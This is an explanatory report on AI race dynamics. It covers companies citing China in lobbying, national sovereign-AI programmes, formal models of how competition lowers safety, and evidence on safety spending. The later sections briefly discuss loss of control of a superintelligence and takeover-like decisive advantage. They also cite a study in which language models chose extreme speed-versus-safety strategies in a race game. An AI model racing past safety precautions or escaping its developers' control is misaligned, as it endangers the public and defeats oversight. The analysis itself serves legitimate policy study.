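Companies also cite the 2030 date. In March 2025 OpenAI described China as determined to lead the world in AI by 2030, in its response to the White House science office's request for ideas for the Action Plan. It asked the government to override state AI laws for companies that worked voluntarily with federal officials, and to guarantee the right to train models on copyrighted material. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American developers could not, OpenAI warned, "the race for AI is effectively over". The New York Times was already suing OpenAI over its use of copyrighted articles, so the company had a strong reason to want this rule regardless of what China did.

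In October 2025, OpenAI asked the US government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. It said China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. The comparison is relevant because electricity is a constraint on data centres. But China's figure includes power for its whole economy, and it doesn't show that a profitable American data centre needs a subsidy.

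Other companies cited competition with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic told the science office in March 2025 that this competition justified tighter chip controls. Nvidia, which would lose sales under them, said it justified looser ones. Choosing between these policies therefore requires separate evidence about what each would do.

OpenAI got some of what it wanted. The Action Plan favours lighter regulation and faster construction, and Trump's December 2025 order targeted state AI laws. Lobbying may have helped, though Trump had cancelled Biden's main AI order in January 2025, before any of the companies submitted comments. By June 2026, OpenAI was proposing federal rules for the most capable models. Its paper *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes should settle how to govern these models, and that the American government is especially well placed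 to shape global rules because it has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match.

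## Efforts and strategies outside the United States and China

By June 2025, Epoch AI had found only two developers outside the United States and China that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP: France's Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Many other governments now fund their own AI models and data centres. Few mention AGI, and most are more worried about depending on foreign AI than about who builds the most capable system first.

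### What governments mean by "sovereign AI"

Sovereign AI is the goal of having models and data centres under national control. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. Almost no country can achieve full control, because chips, data and open-source software come from many countries. *Sovereign AI* (2025) therefore treats sovereignty as a matter of degree and recommends "managed interdependence".

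The usual motive for sovereign AI is fear of losing access to foreign models. In June 2026, British firms that had started building on Anthropic's models lost access overnight because of a decision made in another country. Anthropic said it had received little detail and saw no evidence of a serious flaw. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* calls this "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". In South Korea and Taiwan, part of the motive is cultural and concerns how foreign models answer politically charged questions, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026).

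A government with these worries needs a model that is good enough for its hospitals, banks and army and that nobody abroad can switch off. It can get one without winning a race to AGI, possibly by downloading an open-weight model. Joining that race only makes sense for a country that expects a decisive gain from being first.

The two aims converge if the standard for "good enough" keeps rising. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, quoted in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, says a business can run open models on local machines and still depend on foreign suppliers for the most capable ones, which he calls operational sovereignty without strategic sovereignty. Companies also sell "sovereign" services, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* relays a warning that these can disguise dependence on the United States. A national data centre full of Nvidia chips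 is one example.

### The United Kingdom

Britain hosts one of the world's leading AI laboratories but does not control it, since London-based DeepMind belongs to Google. The government's AI Security Institute tests other organisations' models and does not build frontier models.

The UK government's AI Hardware Plan of June 2026 is worth £1.1 billion, including £750 million for a national AI supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026). The government also promises to spend £150 million of the plan on new kinds of chips from British firms, ITPro's *UK’s AI Hardware Plan welcomed by industry* reports. A guaranteed order helps a chip start-up more than a grant might, because the start-up can show the order to investors.

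A separate £500 million fund invests in British AI companies. The UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* advertises investments of about £1 million to £10 million and up to a million hours of time on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. On chips like Nvidia's H100, running at 40% of their top speed, a million hours is about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or a seventh of the EU's threshold for the most advanced models. That would be enough to train a useful specialised model, but not one near the frontier.

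None of these programmes has AGI as its goal. The autumn 2026 Budget added £140 million for sovereign AI, which the trade body techUK calls "modest by global AI investment standards" in *Budget Bytes*, and at least £415 million for AI security. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). He ruled out only complete reliance, so the government evidently expects to keep using a good deal of foreign technology.

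### The European Union and France

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in May 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. EU law and spending don't depend on that forecast, because the AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which already exist, and most of the public money goes to computing centres that researchers and companies share.

Mistral, based in Paris, is the EU's main developer of general models. It says it is committed to "building the world's most capable models and releasing them openly", and doesn't mention AGI. It launched Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, on 6 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral released the weights on 29 October, after three weeks of extra training. The licence lets anyone download and modify the model, but not sell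 access to it without Mistral's permission.

Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, though it only narrowly beat DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test, by 19.7% to 19.3%. Mistral also claims that Large 4 leads open models in defensive security, but it ranks third on Mistral's own chart of one cybersecurity index, behind models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Large 4 trails the best closed models by a much wider margin. In blind comparisons of answers to programming tasks, graders preferred it to Claude Opus 5.5 only 22% of the time.

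Large 4 is still a considerable achievement given how few chips Mistral used to train it. The company used 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026), whereas the first stage of xAI's Colossus had 100,000, though of an older type. Mistral plans to have a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030.

The EU's public sites, known as AI Factories, mostly use supercomputers that it funds jointly with member states. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, opened in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The Commission also wants several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. France has attracted €109 billion in promised AI investment, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Much of that was to come from foreign investors, including the United Arab Emirates, so data centres in France may be foreign-owned, just as DeepMind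 is based in Britain but owned by Google.

### South Korea

South Korea wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers. The government included this goal in a five-year science plan in June 2026, along with more than 200 trillion won (about $150 billion) in research spending, as 이 (2026) reports in *AI 3대 강국 도약 목표…5년간 R&D 200조 투자*.

South Korea's best-known programme is a contest, begun in 2025, to build national foundation models (large general models that can be adapted to many uses). Five teams started, and the government drops teams at each stage while lending the rest advanced chips. The original target was to reach about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In August 2026 the government eliminated the start-up Motif, while LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced.

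Motif objected to its elimination, with some reason. According to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026), Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points in the evaluation, with expert assessments worth 35 and user assessments 25.

The result also weakens one of the government's claims. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that officials announced South Korea ranked third in the world and that its gap with the leading model had shrunk from 19 points to 16. The 16-point gap depends on Motif's score, and the best model still in the contest was 26 points behind. The third-place ranking had stronger support because all four Korean models beat the main European and Canadian ones, but that was before Mistral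 released Large 4.

By then officials had decided the contest was too small. In April Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos, which Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung described as the start of a new phase of competition. The government now plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a separate "frontier AI" project from early 2027, and participating companies must match it. About 3.85 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. Another 800 billion won would buy roughly a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality training data, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*.

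South Korean officials differ about how good the country's planned frontier AI model should be, and they haven't described the project as an attempt to build AGI. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a model that could compete with leading Chinese open models. President Lee Jae Myung told parliament that the project aimed for "world-leading performance" and called the model "a national strategic asset", according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*.

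Parliament passed the budget on 2 December. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) doesn't list the frontier project, but it includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training people. The project's proposal had about the same amount for those items, so parliament probably left its funding almost intact.

The South Korean government's share is about what Meta plans to spend every nine days on its data centres and other facilities. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes two professors on the original contest. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that it was also meant to produce a frontier model, but "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". The other professor doubts that anyone would use the contest's model once a better Korean one existed.

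Other Korean spending is meant to widen the use of AI. A 250 billion won programme will rent about 2,000 chips to offer a free chatbot to as many as ten million people a day. *3대 메가 프로젝트 총력, 한국형 챗GPT 올해 나온다* (정, 2026) reports that private companies, including SK and Naver, plan 550 trillion won of data centres. Even a tenth of that would far exceed spending on the frontier project.

### The United Arab Emirates

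The United Arab Emirates (UAE) appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017. Its national strategy aims to make the country a leader in AI by 2031. The strategy sets no target for AGI, but the state funds general models. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion parameters, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so Falcon 180B required about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under a fifth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

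People use the word "sovereign" loosely for AI models. In 2025, for example, a state university and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, released K2 Think, a reasoning model they had built on Alibaba's Qwen.

The UAE has energy and money but depends on the United States for chips. G42 is building a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and OpenAI is to be a main user of the first gigawatt. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but it can refuse the next request. The Emirati government had already agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. MGX, a state-backed investment firm, owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so the UAE would profit from AGI even if none of its own laboratories came close to building it.

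### How much computing is that?

The table shows roughly how long each of these chip collections would take to repeat Grok 4's training run, the largest known to Epoch AI (about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP). The estimates assume the chips run at 40% of their top 16-bit speed. That top speed is about 10¹⁵ operations per second for the chips in the British and German machines, 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for Blackwell and 4 × 10¹⁵ for Vera Rubin.

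| Computing | AI chips | Status | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI machine | 5,448 | Open since 2025 | 7 years |
| Mistral's chips for Large 4 | 3,800 | In use in 2026 | 4 years |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | Open since 2025 | 20 months |
| South Korea's frontier project | 10,000 | Planned for 2027 | 1 year |
| G42's American licence, UAE | Up to 35,000 | Approved in November 2025 | 5 months |

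In practice, the public machines would take longer, because scientists in many fields share them. Only the UAE's chips could do the job quickly, and foreign companies may use many of them.

### Six other countries

| Country | Does the government name AGI? | General models | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Not in its 2020 goal of robots that learn by themselves by 2050 | NTT released tsuzumi 2 in October 2025 | ABCI 3.0 opened in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia chips |
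| India | Not in the IndiaAI Mission of March 2024 | The government chose Sarvam AI to build a national model in April 2025 | A public pool of over 34,000 chips by May 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | Not in its 2020 strategy, which aims for the world's top 15 in AI by 2030 | The state's wealth fund launched Humain in May 2025 | US approval for up to 35,000 Blackwell chips in November 2025 |
| Canada | Not in its 2017 strategy, the world's first | Cohere released Command A in March 2025 | A C$2 billion computing strategy from December 2024 |
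| Israel | Not among the aims of its AI programme's second stage (September 2024) | AI21 Labs released Jamba in March 2024 | It chose Nebius to build a national supercomputer in January 2025 |
| Russia | Yes, its 2019 strategy supports research towards "universal (strong)" AI | Sber launched GigaChat in April 2023 | Its fastest listed machine ranked 19th in the world in November 2021 |

Of the six governments, only Russia's names something like AGI as a research aim. But sanctions have cut the country off from most legal supplies of advanced chips since 2022, so whether a government names AGI as an aim is evidently a poor guide to whether its country could build it.

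### Join a leader, pool resources or use leverage

One option for these countries is to join a leader. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The allies would contribute talent and their share of the chip supply chain, and the companies would still make a profit, since they probably wouldn't join willingly otherwise. For a country like Britain, this would cost far less than catching up alone. But a junior partner may get access without a vote on decisions. Access can also disappear quickly, as British firms found in June 2026, and an American government that talks of dominance has little reason to share control unless it needs something in return.

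The allies could instead build a laboratory together, modeled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund jointly because none could easily afford it alone. The same paper cites a 2024 report that the European Commission was considering proposals for €100 billion of AI research over five to seven years, and suggests that this could be the core of a joint project without the United States.

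That would be €14 billion to €20 billion a year, several times the budget of South Korea's frontier project but perhaps a seventh of Meta's capital spending in 2026. Agreement may be a bigger problem than money. The members would have to settle on a site, a director and who may use the finished model, while the leading companies release new models every few weeks. The Human Brain Project, Europe's last attempt at something similar, is a discouraging precedent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* doubts that a joint project would be credible, but suggests that the possibility of one could persuade the United States to include its allies properly. For that to work, American officials would have to find the threat more credible than the paper does.

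A jurisdiction can regulate frontier AI without developing it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but can still influence how companies deploy models and what they have to demonstrate. The EU is the clearest example. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that has to document and test a model for Europe may find it easiest to do the same work for every market, which would spread the European standard without a treaty.

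The EU AI Act constrains a company only as long as the company wants to sell in Europe. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about the rules. A developer that believed it was close to AGI might well give up European sales for a year or two. It could also keep using its best model internally, which the Act may not cover.

Supply chains offer more direct leverage. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and two of the three largest makers of memory chips are South Korean. If these countries withheld supplies, even the richest American developer would soon be affected.

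A boycott of American developers would badly hurt the supplier countries themselves. South Korea's economy depends on selling memory chips to the companies it hopes to catch up with, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. A boycott would also help China, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* acknowledges, and most of the suppliers would hate that outcome. So far, it is mostly the United States that has put pressure on the suppliers. In 2023 the Dutch government restricted ASML's sales to China after months of American lobbying.

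The same suppliers might get more from their position in a negotiation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop further progress towards superintelligence. Its executive council would at first have only those two members, but other states could join later if they had significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands and South Korea could make a good case for a seat. Britain and France would find it harder, since neither makes anything that the leading developers couldn't replace.

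## How a race can lower safety: a formal model and its limits

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) uses a short mathematical model to explain how competition could make AI developers careless, even though a developer that caused a disaster would probably suffer from it along with everyone else. In the model, every team wants to avoid a disaster, but the winner may still run a high risk of causing one.

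### Two teams that know who is ahead

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

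Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the laggard, because that is its chance of success. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, which is the leader's chance of success multiplied by what that success is worth to the laggard. The laggard will therefore cut its safety and overtake if

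s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can choose any safety level up to Δ/e without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

If the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the laggard can win by choosing just under 0.4. Winning at that level is worth just under 0.4 to it, while losing is worth 0.3. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the laggard has to go below 0.2 to win, which gains it nothing because losing is already worth 0.2. The leader therefore wins at 0.4, with a 60% chance of disaster.

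| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

Both teams would do better in the first case if the leader won with complete safety. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the laggard would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But if the leader chose complete safety, the laggard could win at a safety level of just under 0.8, which it would prefer to getting 0.5. The leader knows this, so it cuts its safety in advance.

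The numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because nobody knows how to measure a real company's enmity or score its precautions from 0 to 1.

### More teams and more information

To calculate an average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability matters much more than any time a team can save by skipping precautions. They compare three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everybody's. The table applies their formulas with μ set to 1.

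| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually means more danger. When capabilities are public, this is because the average gap between first and second place is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so it shrinks from μ/3 with two teams to μ/6 with five. More teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

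More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team that doesn't know its own capability has to weigh the average benefit of cutting safety against the average risk. Reducing safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en). A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to cut safety.

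Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which methods would work. Developers in 2026 are probably closer to the public case, because anyone can look up how rivals' released models compare, although the best unreleased ones remain secret.

In a later model of technology races, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk. Rivals may discover that they are almost level and compete harder, or that they are far apart and compete less. The first model's formula for two teams gives the same pattern. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader who learns that its lead is 0.5 can be completely safe, while a leader who learns that it is 0.05 drops to a safety level of 0.1.

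The model suggests that teams could make the race safer by merging, which reduces their number, or by building trust, which reduces enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model to study another remedy, in which developers promise in advance to give away much of any enormous profit. Losing is less bad for a team that would also benefit from a rival's victory.

### How a national declaration could affect safety

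The model contains no governments, so applying it to national declarations requires interpretation. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* quotes a good test case, Trump's statement that he was there to "declare that America is going to win it".

A declaration like this could raise enmity. Developers will value a Chinese victory much less if they come to believe it would mean Chinese control of the world. In the model, with a lead of 0.2, increasing enmity from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%.

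It could also change what people believe about the lead. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told members of Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. With enmity at 0.5, if both sides come to believe that a lead of 0.2 is only 0.1, the leader halves its safety even though the technology hasn't changed.

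Finally, a declaration could attract new competitors by showing how large the prize is. In the formal model, going from two teams to five at an enmity of 0.5 raises the average risk from 42% to 67% when capabilities are public. South Korea's frontier project is a poor example of a declaration drawing in a competitor, because officials there were reacting to an American company's AI model.

A declaration could just as easily make little difference. Companies choose the safety levels, and they may already care so much about beating one another that a president's speech adds nothing. Policy could even improve safety, since subsidies for the leader or export controls on the laggard would widen the lead. But suppose that controls doubled the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 and also doubled enmity from 0.25 to 0.5. The leader's safety would stay at 0.4. A policy's effect on safety therefore depends on how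 it changes both the lead and the enmity.

### What changes when the assumptions change

The model assumes that the contest ends when one team wins. Lawfare objects that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals rapidly copy and distil one another's work. If second place is nearly as good as first, teams have less reason to take risks. But copying also narrows the leader's advantage, which lowers safety, so its overall effect is unclear.

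*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) drops the rule that the highest score always wins. In this model of two states, an advantage in capability only improves a state's odds of winning, and the size of the prize can vary. The smaller the prize, the better a moratorium looks to a purely self-interested state. Suppose winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0.8, and disaster is worth 0. A state then shouldn't accept a 30% risk of disaster to win, because its expected payoff would be only 0.7 even if it were certain to win the race.

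The original model also has a single round. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han and colleagues let teams choose between safe and unsafe work each round until one team completes the required number of steps. Unsafe work is faster, and teams share each round's income from their products in proportion to their speed. If others catch a team working unsafely, it may earn nothing that round. As *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) explains, the chance of disaster grows with the number of times the winner skipped precautions.

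In a short race for a very large prize, the outcome depends on how risky unsafe work is. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. If the chance of disaster is below a third, two unsafe teams do better on average than two safe ones because they finish sooner. Above about 78%, safe behaviour spreads without regulation. In between, unsafe behaviour spreads even though both teams would be better off safe, and this is where regulation can help. So in Han's model, unlike the earlier one, speed is sometimes better for both teams. That conclusion depends heavily on counting a disaster as no more than a lost prize. If the disaster could kill people outside the race, the case for unsafe work would shrink or disappear.

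*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) goes further by letting two firms change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Suppose safety knowledge advances by 0.4 a year. After two years at full speed, a firm's capability would be 1.2 ahead, and the firm would need to pause for three years to let safety knowledge catch up.

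Each firm in this model can make its restraint depend on what the other does, which isn't possible when each chooses only once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the results: a low risk lets racing continue forever, a high risk rules it out, and hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. The last result reverses the advice from the 2013 model. In that model, teams choose only once and ignorance is safest, but firms that want to slow down together need to see whether the other is cheating.

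Another assumption is that safety work always slows development. A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* suggests that teams would need at least some safety for their systems to work well in the real world. That is surely true of much ordinary reliability work, since customers won't pay for an agent that deletes their files. The model applies better to precautions that delay a product without improving it for the buyer, such as two more months of testing for a rare but catastrophic failure.

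The model also treats a disaster as equally bad for everyone. But many AI failures would mainly hurt the company responsible, and two experiments study this kind of private risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played a repeated race in which unsafe moves earned more and brought faster progress, but raised a player's own chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Falling behind drove people to play unsafely. This fits the 2013 model, where the threat to safety comes from a laggard who could still win by taking risks. The experiment is limited evidence about companies, because its players had no staff, regulators or reputation to worry about.

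*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading language models play a similar game. A safe move advanced a player by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, and the race lasted nine rounds on average. The models tended towards extreme strategies, while people's choices varied more. If companies ask AI systems when to release a product, those systems might weigh speed against safety quite differently from human managers.

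Races between states, like races between companies, can lower safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled technology races between countries. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* groups their paper with other work showing that uncertainty and strategic competition can lead to risky deployment or too little investment in safety.

### Does talking about a race create one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the risks of an actual race from those of race rhetoric. They warn that either could make conflict more likely or encourage developers to cut corners on safety. They also look for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

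Ó hÉigeartaigh made a stronger claim in his 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction". As Transformer summarises it, the story of a US-China race for a decisive advantage is false but could become true if China starts racing because Americans keep saying that it already is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the further argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

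Transformer gives some evidence that talk of a race with China benefits those who promote it. In 2017, Sam Altman sought billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI and warned American intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests before powerful models were released. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Here, talk of a race worked directly against a safety rule, which it could do even if no one in China heard it.

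There is less evidence that the talk has changed Chinese behaviour. Transformer's best example comes from Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is believable, but it is one person's remark. The clause on general AI in China's 2026 Five-Year Plan is also weak evidence, because the city of Beijing had used similar words before the American commission proposed its Manhattan Project. If Chinese policy hardens, it will be difficult to separate the effect of American speeches from that of American chip controls.

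Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions the idea of a race in another way. She argues that even a country that cares only about itself does not clearly benefit from going fast. A city gains nothing by being the first to drag a Trojan horse through its gates. Her argument doesn't depend on whether Chinese leaders are racing.

### Does a race defeat its own purpose?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to superintelligence is extremely dangerous if two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race are both true. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

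A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It would be less likely to attack if it could steal the research and keep up, but then the leader would gain no lasting advantage. Losing control of the AI would also be more likely, because it would probably have to improve extremely fast for its owner to overpower every rival before they could respond, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if an American project meant to protect democracy succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign rivals, which could end American democracy.

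In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar case and add that the United States might lose the race. They don't think China is set on racing to superintelligence yet, so they want the United States to avoid provoking it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it thinks the other will too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table appears to swap these last two numbers.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same. Inspections could therefore miss many violations and still give each state enough confidence to hold back.

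The conclusion depends on assigning a value of 2 to winning alone. Someone who thinks winning alone is worth 12 is in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are reasons to think the true value is low, but they don't prove it, and a leader who expects to personally control the superintelligence might disagree.

An agreement is also more likely to hold if inspectors would notice cheating quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and compares it with the expected value of breaking it first. Suppose that winning is worth 2, losing is worth nothing, and a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the other side notices quickly, the cheating state has a 50% chance of winning, so cheating is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 2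 = 0.8, less than the 1 from keeping the agreement. If slow detection raises that chance to 80%, cheating is worth 1.28 and the agreement probably collapses.

Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be fairly easy to detect because it would need enormous data centres. They admit that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

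Their argument is strongest against proposals like the 2024 commission's Manhattan Project for AGI. It barely applies to a government that mainly wants to sell chips and models abroad, because that aim doesn't depend on a decisive military advantage.

### The case for a large lead

Supporters of racing reply that a rival may be racing anyway, in which case a country that slows down merely gives up its lead. But a country well ahead has time to stop for a few months and make its systems safe before the rival catches up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI, and that the free world's survival was at stake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes this view, says that most leaders of the top AI companies advocate racing.

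Katzke and Futerman's own example supports the reply. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A government that considers both outcomes equally disastrous will choose to build. If it thought the chance of China building one was only 5%, it would hold back. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether China is racing, and China's official documents and chip policy suggest that it isn't.

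The 2013 model also partly supports the reply, since a leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead. But the lead that counts is the one over the most threatening rival, which may be in the same country. Suppose an American company leads the best Chinese developer by 0.3, with an enmity of 0.6, and another American company by 0.05, with an enmity of 0.2. Against the Chinese developer alone, it could choose a safety level of 0.5, but the American rival limits it to 0.25. Slowing China down further would not change that. This example is probably closer to the real situation than a single American team with a comfortable lead over China, because first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index typically changes hands after about seven weeks. The companies would need an agreement among themselves, or a law binding them all, before they could use the national lead for safety work.

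Katzke and Futerman object that a rival might attack if it sees the leader pulling far ahead, and that a rival that still hopes to win will stay close enough to leave no time for safety. This is a serious objection if the rival believes superintelligence would be decisive. If China's leaders don't believe that, a large American lead is much less likely to start a war, but the United States also has less reason to hurry.

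The leader also has to be willing to use its lead for safety work. In the model it always is, because a team that is sure of winning gains nothing by finishing early. A real company that is six months ahead can earn six months of extra revenue by releasing its system immediately, and its investors may expect it to.

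## Whether rivalry has changed safety investment: evidence from companies and governments

In the formal models, safety is a number that each team chooses. No real developer publishes audited figures for what it spends on safety, and such figures would be hard to draw up because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes the model both safer and a better product. Studies of whether rivalry has reduced safety investment (money, staff, computing power or delay) therefore have to rely on indirect measures, and none of them is very good.

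### What outsiders can count

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at CSET, found about 30,000 papers on AI safety from 2017 to 2022. The yearly number rose by 315% over that period, but safety made up only about 2% of AI research. The Observatory's broad definition of safety includes work on fairness. Its figures end in the year ChatGPT appeared, so they can't show the effect of competition since then. A company that kept its safety research secret would also lower the share without spending less.

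Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field on the online forum LessWrong, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. He had to guess the size of many teams, including those inside the large companies. Still, the field almost certainly grew while competition intensified, but it is much less clear whether it kept pace with the rest of the industry.

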